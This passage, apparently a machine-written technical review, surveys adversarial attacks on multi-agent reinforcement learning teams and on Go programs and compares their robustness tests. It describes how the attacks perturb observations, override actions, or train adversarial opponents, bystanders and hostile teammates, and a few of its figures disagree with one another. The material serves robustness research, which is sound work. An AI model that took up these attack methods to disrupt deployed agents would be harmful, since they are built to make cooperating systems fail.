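Softmax turns the estimates into probabilities, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The agents with the largest changes become the next victims. A separate network predicts when an attack would reduce the team's estimated value most.

The rule predicts which agents would change most if the team learned from the attack, but a frozen team doesn't learn. Lee and colleagues describe the agents it selects as the ones that come to help, though the rule doesn't check whether they were actually moving to help. On the two maps where they examined it, the rule still produced more severe attacks than choosing the agents closest to the first victim.

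Averaged over six SMAC maps and five seeds, the win rate of ordinary QMIX teams fell from 98.7% to 78.6% under random action attacks, to 69.6% under an earlier learned attack, and to 39.4% under Wolfpack. Win rates under Wolfpack ranged from 10.4% on `MMM` to 84.4% on `3s_vs_3z`, where the earlier learned attack reduced the win rate more.

Wolfpack's budget limits the number of attacked steps, regardless of how many agents the attack overrides at each step. On `8m`, with three agents in the second group, one four-step attack can override ten actions. An attack on one agent at a time could override only four actions in the same four steps.

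Lee and colleagues also trained teams against the Wolfpack attack, and those teams won 93.4% of battles under it. Teams trained with four published robust training methods averaged between 50.5% and 59.1%, while teams trained with random action attacks averaged 63.5%.

### Attackers who know less

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker has the victims' networks. Andam and colleagues asked what an attacker can do without access to the networks, the agents' actions, the rewards or the training environment. Their attacker knows the number of agents and the size and range of their observations, and can make small changes to those observations.

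If the attacker can also read the observations, it can use the Misalign attack. Agents that cooperate usually receive related information, so it is often possible to predict one agent's observation from the others'. Misalign trains a network $g$ to do this, then looks for changes that make the predictions as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \big\| g(o_{-i} + \delta_{-i}) - (o_i + \delta_i) \big\|^2$$

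Here $o_{-i}$ stands for the observations of all agents except $i$, and no single input may change by more than $\epsilon$. Two robots that have to lift a shelf together might each see it in a slightly different place and fail to meet, even though both errors are small.

An attacker who cannot read the observations can use the Hadamard attack, which adds fixed-size changes in perpendicular directions. For two agents with two inputs each, the changes could be $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ and $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$. The attack requires no data about the team.

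Andam and colleagues ran both attacks on 22 tasks: ten in which agents gather food on a grid, six with warehouse robots, and six StarCraft battles. They compared the results with those of an imitation attack, which trains a copy of the victims' policy from recorded observations and actions and then attacks the copy. In six of the ten food-gathering tasks, at least one of the new attacks did at least as much damage as imitation. Misalign beat imitation at many budgets in five of the six StarCraft battles, and came close to a white-box attack in two. Observations from only 1,000 steps could be enough to train Misalign's network.

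The Hadamard attack was less reliable. It usually beat random noise in the warehouse and food tasks but had little advantage in three StarCraft battles. Part of the reason may be that the number of inputs it disturbs is limited to the largest power of two that doesn't exceed the total. In the battle of ten Marines against eleven, it disturbs 64 of each agent's 105 inputs. This can't be the whole explanation, because it disturbs 256 of 285 in another of the three battles.

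Misalign's network can also select which agents to attack. It picks those whose observations are easiest to predict, on the assumption that they hold information the whole team shares. Selecting the Hadamard attack's victims this way lowered returns by a further 11.5 percentage points on average in the food tasks and by about 6 points in the other two groups. In a few settings, it did slightly worse than random selection.

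They recommend reporting how long episodes last, because an attack may delay a task without preventing it. In one food-gathering task, the largest budget increased episode length by 286%. Their main score is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the returns before averaging. This reduces the influence of outliers, but it can also hide the failures that a robustness test is meant to find. If a team scored 0 in 12 of 50 episodes and 1 in the rest, its ordinary mean would be 0.76 and its interquartile mean would be 1.

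"Black-box" can also describe an attacker with much more access. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AdapAM, which needs no access to the victims' networks but records their observations and actions to train copies of the agents. At each step, a separate policy uses the full state to select one victim and one harmful action, and the attack then finds a small change that makes the victim's copy take that action. During development, the attacker may also control the victim's actions directly. Andam and colleagues do not assume any of this access.

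AdapAM cut the win rate of QMIX teams from 100% to 0% on two SMAC maps with eight or nine agents, and did the same in two football tasks. On two maps with 24 and 27 agents, it cut win rates to 22% and 28%, a large effect for an attack on one agent at a time. Teams trained with ROMANCE, a robust method that Lee and colleagues also tested, did little better. ROMANCE trains teams against attackers that override actions, so this kind of training may not protect against false observations.

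Chen and colleagues compared AdapAM with an attack they call MASafe and attribute to Guo and colleagues. They describe it as random noise on all agents' observations, whereas MARLSafe's state test follows a gradient. The noise still beat AdapAM on the two largest maps, where it changed observations by up to 0.37 and 0.39, about twice as much as AdapAM did. RTCA's random noise, limited to 0.1 and two agents, had almost no effect. Random noise can therefore look harmless or devastating depending on its size and how many agents receive it.

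### Messages

Standen and colleagues counted few experiments that attack the messages between trained agents. The StarCraft teams described here exchange no messages during a battle.

Chen and colleagues included a particle task in which agents must communicate. AdapAM lowered the team's reward there from −9.72 to −38.80, and random noise on every agent lowered it to −37.71. In this task, a received message is part of the observation, so these disturbances could have changed messages and other inputs at once. To learn how much of the damage came from each, a tester would have to disturb only the inputs that carry messages, then only the others.

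When agents exchange messages, an attack on one sender may affect as many agents as an attack on every agent's sensors. For example, if one warehouse robot broadcasts that an aisle is blocked, changing that broadcast once can misdirect every robot that hears it. A filter that discards suspicious messages may help, but a test of the filter should let the attacker learn from what it rejects. Otherwise the test shows only that the filter stops attacks designed without it in mind.

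### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The attacks differ in almost every setting that affects a score:

| Attack | Environment and training of the victims | Victims | Budget | Attacker's knowledge | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | One SMAC map; QMIX | One, fixed | Total change to the observation | Victim's network, environment | Win rate, reward |
| Guo and colleagues, state test | Two SMAC maps; QMIX, MAPPO | Not specified; Chen and colleagues take it to be all | 0.05 per input | Victims' networks | Win rate over 32 episodes |
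| Pham and colleagues, c-MBA | Four divided robots, one particle task; MADDPG | One to three | Limit per input or on the total change | Policies, observations, a learned model | Reward lost, relative to other attacks |
| *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, RTCA | Four SMAC maps; QMIX, VDN | Mainly one or two, new at each step | 0.1 per input | Victims' networks, full state, rewards | Win rate over 32 episodes |
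| Lee and colleagues, Wolfpack | Six SMAC maps; mainly QMIX | One, then a group | Number of steps with overridden actions | All value estimates, full state | Win rate over five seeds |
| Andam and colleagues | 22 tasks; MAPPO, QMIX | All or some | Several limits per input | Observations, or none | Interquartile mean return over 50 episodes |
| Chen and colleagues, AdapAM | Four SMAC maps, two football and two particle tasks; QMIX, ROMANCE | One, new at each step | Smallest change found, at every step | Observations, actions, full state, rewards | Win rate, reward |

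Four of the papers tested QMIX teams on `2s3z`, and comparing only those results removes some of these differences. Win rates after an attack were 0% for Lin and colleagues, 9.38% for MARLSafe's state test, 52% for RTCA with one victim and 10% with two, and 39.8% for Wolfpack. Lin and colleagues' 2020 attack could disturb the same agent throughout the battle, while Wolfpack could act only during short periods, so the 0% result does not show that theirs is the strongest attack.

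The attack budgets can't be converted into one another. Lin and colleagues limit the sum of all changes to an observation, while MARLSafe and RTCA limit each change separately. With 100 inputs, a limit of 0.05 per input allows a total change of 5. Wolfpack doesn't change observations, so neither limit applies to it.

Even the same basic attack gives very different results. MARLSafe's gradient step left QMIX with 9.38% at a budget of 0.05. In the RTCA experiments, the same type of gradient step with twice that budget left 65% with one victim and 13% with two. If MARLSafe disturbed all five agents, the number of victims probably explains most of the gap, though the two groups also trained their own teams. When Chen and colleagues reran the attack by Lin and colleagues on four other maps, it left QMIX with 25% to 47%, compared with 0% in the original experiment.

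To rank attacks, a tester would have to run them on the same frozen teams, with the same victims, budget and attacker knowledge. Several of these papers do part of this for their baselines, so comparisons within them are more informative than comparisons between papers. But the group that proposes an attack also chooses the settings and adapts the older attacks, and it has more reason to tune its own attack than the others.

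### What a successful or failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a team can do badly under a particular disturbance, but it doesn't show how likely that failure is in ordinary use. Attacking two agents with RTCA reduced a QMIX team's win rate on `3s5z` to 0%, but the same team won 94% of its battles with random noise of the same maximum size on two agents.

A successful attack on a trained team doesn't rule out that the same training algorithm could produce a better one. *Model and Method*, a paper on attacks during training, argues that attacks on finished teams may exaggerate the danger because the learner never trained against them. The Wolfpack results partly support this, since teams trained against that attack held up well, but this training may not help against other kinds of attack.

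A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. In RTCA's experiments, the QMIX team on `3s5z` won 90% of its battles undisturbed and 81% when ATLA, another attack taken from single-agent research, targeted two of its agents. A tester who had tried only ATLA might have called the team robust. RTCA, with the same limit on each input and the same number of victims, left it with no wins in 32 battles.

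When an attack fails, the attacker may simply have learned badly. The paper on RTCA suggests that ATLA failed because its attacker had to learn false observations for the whole team at once. When Pham and colleagues adapted the attack by Lin and colleagues to a particle task, the policy meant to lower the team's reward never learned to lower it much, so the attack built on that policy did little damage.

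For a frozen team $\pi$, let $J(\pi, \chi)$ be its expected return under attack $\chi$. If a tester tries attacks $\chi_1, \dots, \chi_K$, all within the permitted set $\mathcal{X}$, then

$$\min_{\chi \in \mathcal{X}} J(\pi, \chi) \;\le\; \min_{k = 1, \dots, K} J(\pi, \chi_k)$$

A team's true worst-case return is no higher than the lowest return found in testing, apart from sampling error due to the finite number of episodes. Trying another attack can only lower that figure or leave it unchanged. A tester should therefore run several different kinds of attack and report the lowest return for each team, along with the attacks that did less damage.

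## Tests that replace teammates or opponents

A tester can change one of the other agents while leaving every sensor, action and message alone. Suppose a robot from another supplier joins two warehouse robots that trained together. Its sensors and messages work normally and the warehouse is unchanged, but it passes oncoming robots on the left, and the other two expect it to pass on the right.

Single-agent testing has no direct equivalent of replacing a teammate or opponent. From one agent's point of view, a new partner changes the probabilities of the next state, as Malenfant's averaged environment shows. A wet floor does too, but a partner can also react to what the agent does, and one that has learned to cause harm can keep creating the situations the agent handles worst. It has to do this with legal actions, whereas an attacker who falsifies observations can show the agent things that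 never happened.

### Opponents that win by falling over

*Adversarial Policies* tested this idea with simulated robots in four two-player contests. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The researchers froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's total. The new opponent had no access to the victim's network.

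In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of episodes and the adversarial one won 86%, although it never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Two control experiments help explain this. In the first, blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of episodes, so an unfamiliar sight alone was not enough to make the runner fall. In the second, the runner always saw the blocker in a typical starting position, whatever the blocker actually did. This "masked" runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of episodes, but it beat the adversarial one 99% of the time. The adversarial blocker therefore won because of what the runner saw, not because it got in the runner's way.

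The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where an adversary that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims it won only 62% and 45% of episodes, fewer than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse when the wrestlers were four-legged "ants". The researchers suggest that victims are harder to attack when the adversary controls fewer of their inputs (15 for ants and 24 for humanoids). But a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple, so either difference could explain the result.

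Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. A runner retrained against both did better, but the ordinary blocker still won 57% of episodes, up from 48%. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first had. These adversaries won by tripping the runner instead, so retraining had apparently removed one weakness and left another.

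### The Go program KataGo

These runners were not especially good at their task, so a much stronger player might have been harder to fool. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, measured in visits. With 4,096 visits per move, it was already much stronger than any human.

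The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. After blocking this attack, they trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This "cyclic" attack won over 97% of games at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo used ten million visits of search per move. Training the second adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

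The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single ranking of playing strength can represent these results, so even a very high rating doesn't rule out a serious weakness. Human experts also learned the cyclic attack and beat several superhuman programs with it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. KataGo's developers had already started some of its training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns to train against each other, and they built a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

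| Defence | Visits per move | New attack | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions, December 2023 network | 512 | KataGo gives away two stones | 91% |
| Special positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | Cyclic | 65% |
| Special positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 42% |
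| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% |

The defences had some effect. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack took fairly little compute, and after each round KataGo could usually beat the adversary it had just trained against. But it didn't learn to defend against cyclic attacks in general. The new ones differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a human defender.

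The original adversary never beat the KataGo network that had practised on the special positions, so that network would have scored perfectly on a test suite containing only that adversary. After further training against the network, the adversary won 92% of games.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later reported a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network so that it could better relate distant parts of the board. The cyclic attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against their convolutional network and 23.91% of the time against the mixed one, on positions from 24 games that Wang and colleagues had published. But an adversary trained against the mixed network might still find other positions where it fails.

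Go programs of this kind learn mainly by playing themselves, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the weakness. Training against a varied population might help, but it has not solved the problem in a simpler setting. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-player fighting game in which most agents trained with population methods were harder to exploit than one trained alone. A newly trained opponent still learned to beat each population-trained agent more than half the time, and human players beat these agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

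The text concludes that none of the methods came close to a Nash equilibrium. In a symmetric game, a win rate above 50% proves that the losing policy is not an equilibrium, but a win rate of 97% would suggest a much larger gap than one of 51%.

### Bystanders

An adversary can be a neutral agent rather than an opponent, sharing the victims' surroundings but taking no part in their task. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained such agents in SMAC, where they were extra units belonging to neither side, and in a driving simulator, where they were other cars.

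The attacker doesn't know the victims' rewards or networks, and sees only part of the environment until the episode ends. This makes it hard to tell which actions were useful. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a network $M$ to estimate a reward for each step from the neutral agents' observations $o_t$, by minimising

$$\Big(R_{\text{end}} - \sum_t M(o_t)\Big)^2$$

where $R_{\text{end}}$ is large if the victims failed and zero if they succeeded. The network thus learns to divide the final result among the steps that led to it.

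| Task | Victims' success without attack | With neutral adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC, one Marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| SMAC, one Colossus against 30 Zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| SMAC, `8m` | 95% | 8% |
| SMAC, `MMM` | 96% | 0% |
| Highway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

It is less clear why the victims failed. The neutral units might confuse them, as the fallen blocker confused the runner, or physically obstruct them. Masking the neutral units from the victims, or testing with neutral units that stand still, would help distinguish these explanations.

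In the driving results, a collision caused by a hostile car is not necessarily evidence that the victim's policy was bad, because even the best possible driver may be unable to avoid somebody who wants a crash. *Adversarial Policies* avoided cooperative tasks such as driving for this reason.

Here too, retraining hurt performance without an attack. On one SMAC map, retraining victims against the neutral adversaries raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. This drop would not show up if only the win rate under attack were measured.

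### Faulty and hostile teammates

MARLSafe's traitor test did not show how much of the damage came from losing a useful teammate and how much from gaining a harmful one. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) describes an attack in which one or a few hostile agents try to steer the rest. Peng and colleagues object that its victims, too, may have failed simply because they had lost an ally.

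A tester can separate the two effects with one extra condition. Let $J_{\text{normal}}$ be the return of the intact team, $J_{\text{idle}}$ the return when one agent does nothing, and $J_{\text{hostile}}$ the return when an adversary controls that agent. Then

$$J_{\text{normal}} - J_{\text{hostile}} = (J_{\text{normal}} - J_{\text{idle}}) + (J_{\text{idle}} - J_{\text{hostile}})$$

Suppose three warehouse robots deliver 20 parcels when all work normally, 13 when one stays parked, and 7 when that robot is hostile. The hostile robot reduces deliveries by 13 parcels, seven because the team lacks its help and six because of what it does. A parked robot can also block an aisle, so the tester should park it out of the way.

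Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, dealt with the loss of an ally through their choice of task. In their StarCraft battle, four Marines face three. If one of the four turns hostile, the other three still have a fair fight. (In distributed computing, a Byzantine fault is one in which a component may do anything at all, including the worst possible thing.)

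In their threat model, an attacker takes over one agent at the start of an episode and keeps control of it until the end. The other agents don't know which one it is, or whether there is one. Each agent $i$ has a hidden type $\theta^i$, which is 1 if it is hostile and 0 otherwise. Earlier robust methods, in this account, looked for the policy

$$\arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big]$$

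where $V_\theta(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, $\hat\pi$ is the attacker's policy, and $p(\theta)$ is the probability of each combination of types before the episode begins. The agents trust everybody to the same degree throughout. Li, Guo and colleagues replace $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta \mid H)$, the probability given the history $H$ that an agent has observed. An agent can then cooperate normally with teammates that behave well and become wary of one that doesn't. In practice, a second network estimates these probabilities.

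EIR-MAPPO was tested by attacking each agent in turn, with five seeds per agent, which gave 20 attacks on the team of four StarCraft Marines. In all three test environments, it came close to the highest reward achievable under attack and did about as well as a version that was given the identity of the hostile agent. Averaged over several kinds of disturbance, its reward was 25.45% higher than the baselines' in StarCraft and just under 6% higher in the other two environments.

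Recordings of the battles show how a hostile Marine can mislead a team. In one battle, the team had trained with the older kind of robust objective. The hostile Marine walked forward as if to help, so two damaged Marines retreated. This left a third, badly damaged Marine exposed, and the enemy killed it at once.

EIR-MAPPO's theoretical advantage is guaranteed only as time goes to infinity, when agents have seen enough to know each other's types. StarCraft battles are short, so only the experiments support the method there.

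Faults don't always stay with one agent. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, present MARTA, a training method in which a separate learner, the Switcher, decides at each step whether an agent should malfunction and which one. The faulty agent then acts at random or follows a policy trained to do harm. The Switcher maximises

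$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + c\,\mathbf{1}_t\big)\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward, $\mathbf{1}_t$ is 1 if the Switcher causes a fault at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the price of a fault. With a high price, it pays to cause faults only where they do most damage. In a traffic task, the Switcher concentrated on intersections and on the points where vehicles enter and leave. Another version has a fixed budget of faults instead of a price.

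Adding MARTA to QMIX raised the final return under faults by 11.1% in the traffic task, 21.4% in a pursuit task and 44.6% in food gathering. In SMACv2, the gain was 114.9% with three Marines but 9.3% with eight. Mguni and colleagues point out that small teams have less redundancy, so each failure matters more and preparing for failures may help more.

MARTA performed about as well as EIR-MAPPO when one fixed agent was prone to faults, and better when any agent could fail at any step. The second result is fair evidence about moving faults, but EIR-MAPPO was designed for a faulty agent that stays the same all episode. Identifying the agent that just misbehaved is of little use if the faulty agent changes from step to step. The experiments also used only three seeds and reported each run's best checkpoint, chosen under the same kind of fault as in the test. Choosing the best of many noisy results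 tends to inflate scores.

Both methods assume that a hostile agent wants to minimize the team's reward. A real attacker may have a different goal, such as making one customer's parcels always arrive late. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, allow for a continuous range of goals. To make the problem manageable, they group adversarial policies into a finite number of types by how a reference team performs against them. They report that their method, BATPAL, beat existing ones under a wide variety of attacks.

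### Physical robots

Nearly all of this evidence comes from games and simulations. Li, Guo and colleagues listed robot swarms as future work in their Byzantine study, and Mguni and colleagues tested MARTA only in simulation. Two related projects, the minority-influence attack and *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), did test their methods on real robot swarms. The second trains agents to depend less on what they have observed, so that they don't overreact to a misbehaving teammate. Simin Li worked on both projects, so they are not independent evidence that such results carry over to hardware.

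Physical trials can reveal effects of a hostile robot that a simulator leaves out, such as wheels slipping after a collision. But they are slow, which limits the number of runs. If a team completes ten independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Partners who mean well

A new teammate can cause a failure even when it shares the team's goal. If one team of robots has learned to avoid collisions perfectly by keeping left and another by keeping right, a mixed team will crash. Disturbing either team's sensors would not reveal this problem, as Tessera and colleagues recognised when they warned about teams that rely on fixed conventions.

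The simplest test is to mix agents from separate training runs. Suppose a tester trains $K$ pairs of agents and writes $J(\pi_1^i, \pi_2^j)$ for the return when the first agent comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. The cross-play score is the average over all mixed pairs:

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} J(\pi_1^i, \pi_2^j)$$

A large gap between this score and that of the original pairs means the agents have learned conventions that outsiders don't share. Researchers call the ability to work with new partners without practice zero-shot coordination. The card game Hanabi is a common test, since players can easily learn private signals. But if an algorithm always produces robots that keep left, they will get an excellent cross-play score but still crash into robots that keep right.

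Knott and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed unit testing from software engineering. Each of their tests puts an agent in an awkward kitchen situation in the cooking game Overcooked, or pairs it with an unusual partner, and checks whether it responds sensibly. They used the tests to evaluate three proposals for making agents more robust, and found effects that were generally not visible in the average reward. Developers can also see from a failed test what went wrong, which they cannot see from a low average. However, the tests cover only situations that somebody thought of.

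Melting Pot, a test suite that DeepMind released in 2021, takes agents that developers have trained in a game and places them in a population with agents they have never encountered. The trained agents may be the minority or the majority. The games include competitive and mixed-motive ones, so a good score may require cooperating with some unfamiliar agents and being cautious towards others.

Developers could also search for difficult partners automatically, but ordinary adversarial training doesn't produce a useful test partner in a cooperative game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) illustrates this with a game in which two agents collect coins. The adversarial partner learned to collect none, and every agent tested with it scored zero, regardless of the agent's ability.

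The proposed solution is to search only among rational partners. A partner's policy $\mu$ is rational if it is the best response to at least one possible teammate $\nu$:

$$\mu \in \arg\max_{\mu'} J(\mu', \nu)$$

A partner that never collects coins fails this condition if collecting them would earn more with every teammate. One that walks anticlockwise around other agents passes, because that is sensible with a teammate that does the same. In one case, the search found that the victim acted as if agents would move around each other clockwise. In another, two agents each waited for the other to step aside, and neither made progress. Both are real weaknesses that the developers could fix.

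The effect of a new teammate or opponent can also depend on the environment. Robots with opposite passing rules may work together well in wide aisles but get stuck in narrow ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a training method for two-player games that selects the environment and the other player together for a similar reason. A second method, MADRID, searches for situations that a trained policy handles badly, without first training an adversary.

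### Is this robustness?

Partner generalisation can reasonably be counted as robustness. A new teammate is a departure from the training conditions, and in practice may be a more common one than a calculated attack on a sensor. The line between a faulty partner and a different one is also hard to draw, since in the mixture that Li, Mao and colleagues use for disturbed actions, a faulty partner becomes a different one as $\epsilon$ rises to 1.

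One argument against treating a new partner as a disturbance is that disturbances normally have a size, and a new partner has no obvious one. A partner that drives on the left instead of the right may differ by only a tiny change to its program, yet cause a crash at every junction. It is also unclear which agent has failed when two competent agents work together badly. And no agent can do well with every partner, since some partners make success impossible.

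It seems most useful to include these tests on a robustness platform but to report them separately from tests with noise and faults. Part of the objection can also be met by comparing an agent with the best that anyone could do with the same partner $\nu$:

$$\max_{\mu} J(\mu, \nu) - J(\pi, \nu)$$

If a partner makes success impossible, both terms are zero and the agent is not penalized. If a partner keeps left, the first term is high, so an agent that crashes into it gets a poor result. The tester usually has to estimate the first term by training an agent for that partner, and if that training goes badly, the agent under test will look better than it is.

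Researchers must choose the test partners whatever calculation they use, and this choice can decide which agent wins. Suppose robot A delivers 18 parcels with partners that keep right and 6 with partners that keep left, while robot B delivers 13 with either. If 80% of the test partners keep right, A averages 15.6 and wins. If half of them do, A averages 12 and B wins. A laboratory that reports only "performance with unseen partners" omits the mix of partners that determines the ranking.

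Fixed partners make results comparable, but developers can train against them once they are public, and the KataGo experiments show how misleading the scores may then become. Keeping some partners secret helps, but it doesn't replace training a new adversary against each agent, because a partner chosen in advance can't adapt to that agent's weaknesses.

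## Large experiments that compare many disturbances at once

Most of the experiments described so far use one kind of attack or partner, so they can't show whether a team that passes one test would also pass another. To find out, researchers have to put the same trained teams through many tests. The largest such study of cooperative teams seems to be the one Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, which used about 230,000 hours of computing on graphics cards.

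### The design

Li and colleagues trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO on 18 tasks:

| Environment | Tasks | Steps per episode | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | Six, including pushing a block, stacking blocks and throwing an object from hand to hand | About 80 | Simulation of a real robot hand |
| Drone swarms | Six, including flying in formation and avoiding obstacles | About 1,600 | Simulation of real drones |
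| Traffic | Three: traffic lights on a 5×5 grid, a line of cars catching up with a leader, and a line slowing down | About 1,000 | Traffic simulator |
| Voltage control | Three, with 6, 22 and 38 agents | About 200 | Real power-grid data |

They also varied 15 hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the size of the network. They trained teams with the default settings, then changed one setting at a time. Each trained team went through 27 evaluations: one without a disturbance, 13 during the disturbances listed earlier, and 13 starting from the states those disturbances left behind. With five seeds, they calculate the total as

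$$5 \times 27 \times 18 \times 34 = 82{,}620 \text{ experiments}$$

where 34 is the number of models with different settings. An "experiment" is therefore one evaluation of a trained team, and each training run counts as 27 experiments.

The product has no factor for the three algorithms, although Li and colleagues' slides give the same product and name all three. The appendix doesn't explain the 34. It lists 17 general alternatives to the default settings, six for MADDPG and five shared by MAPPO and HAPPO, which makes 28, or 29 with the default. Counting each algorithm's settings separately, including the defaults, gives 69, because network sharing has to be left out for HAPPO. The number of trained teams and the computation needed for each evaluation therefore can't be reliably calculated from the 82,620.

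### Do good teams cope better?

Li and colleagues first checked whether teams that earned high returns without disturbances also earned high returns with them. They put returns from different tasks on a common scale and calculated Pearson correlations. The correlations were high overall but weakened as the disturbances did more damage.

The reported r = 0.85 measures how closely the correlation between undisturbed performance and robustness follows the severity of the disturbance, not the correlation itself. The matching figure for resilience is 0.76. The positive sign makes sense if damage counts as a negative change in performance.

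The pattern held for random, one-step and learned attacks, but not clearly for action disturbances (r = 0.37, p = 0.19). Li and colleagues attribute this to MADDPG, which was unusually good at handling a single disturbed agent. Without those results, the correlation rose to 0.69. For environmental disturbances, the correlation was 0.99 but not statistically significant, probably because one disturbance and three algorithms give only three points.

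Part of this finding follows from the way the scores work. The robustness score is the return during a disturbance, not the loss that the disturbance causes. Suppose the undisturbed returns of a group of teams have a standard deviation of $\sigma_C$, and their losses have a standard deviation of $\sigma_L$ and are unrelated to how good the teams are. The correlation between undisturbed and disturbed returns is then

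$$\frac{\sigma_C}{\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_L^2}}$$

With $\sigma_C = 10$ and $\sigma_L = 2$, the correlation is 0.98, and if a harsher disturbance raises $\sigma_L$ to 20, it falls to 0.45. The correlation weakens as it did in the study, even though the better teams in this example never lose less than the others. Training for high undisturbed returns may still be good advice under mild disturbances, because a team that starts higher ends up higher. But the correlation doesn't show that such training reduces the loss.

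No algorithm was clearly the most robust overall. MADDPG did better when actions were disturbed, and MAPPO and HAPPO did better when observations were disturbed. Li and colleagues suggest that MADDPG benefits from the random noise it adds to actions throughout training, which is plausible because that noise resembles the disturbances in the test. They attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO to their centralised critic, but MADDPG has centralised critics too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

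### Robust but not resilient, and the reverse

Robustness and resilience were also only weakly related under severe disturbances. In one example, a pair of drones was resilient but not robust. False observations pushed the drones off their targets, and they reached roughly the right area but couldn't hold their positions. Once the noise stopped, they flew to their targets without trouble.

In the other example, the environment contained more and larger obstacles, but the drones reached their shared target with only minor collisions. In the resilience test, they started close to the target, and one accelerated too quickly and overshot. Both then struggled to settle. The team was robust but not resilient. The appendix has the headings of the two examples swapped.

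The second example also shows how much a resilience score can depend on the starting position. The drones failed from a position that looks easier than the usual one, apparently because they had rarely started there in training. Placing them near the target without any earlier disturbance might produce the same failure.

### Does robustness carry over?

Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of the 13 disturbances to see whether one test can predict another. Correlations were lower between disturbances of different kinds (observation, action and environmental) than between disturbances of the same kind. They were also lower between disturbances of one agent and disturbances of all agents.

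They checked these differences with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the differences between group averages with the variation within each group. The ratio of the two is called F, and a large F is unlikely if the groups differ only by chance.

| Comparison | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of disturbance | F(2, 153) = 9.53, p < 0.001 | F(2, 153) = 14.51, p < 0.001 |
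| One agent or all agents | F(1, 142) = 4.36, p < 0.05 | F(1, 142) = 7.00, p < 0.05 |

Judging by the numbers in brackets, the first test used 156 correlations and the second 144, but 13 disturbances form only 78 different pairs. The tests most likely used a full table in which every pair appears twice, as A with B and as B with A. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the F values. The differences between kinds of disturbance would still be significant at the usual 5% level, but the differences between one victim and all agents probably wouldn't be.

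The comparison of victims also used different budgets, stated as 0.1 when all agents were disturbed and 0.2 or more when only one was. A low correlation could therefore come from the number of victims, the size of the disturbance, or both. Testing one victim and all agents at the same budgets would be fairer.

Only one of the 13 disturbances is environmental, and it is scored differently from the rest. Li and colleagues drew 50 sets of environment parameters and reported the worst result. The worst of 50 runs depends heavily on rare failures, which may lower this score's correlation with the others. One of the parameters, the probability of reusing stored training data, shouldn't affect a frozen team.

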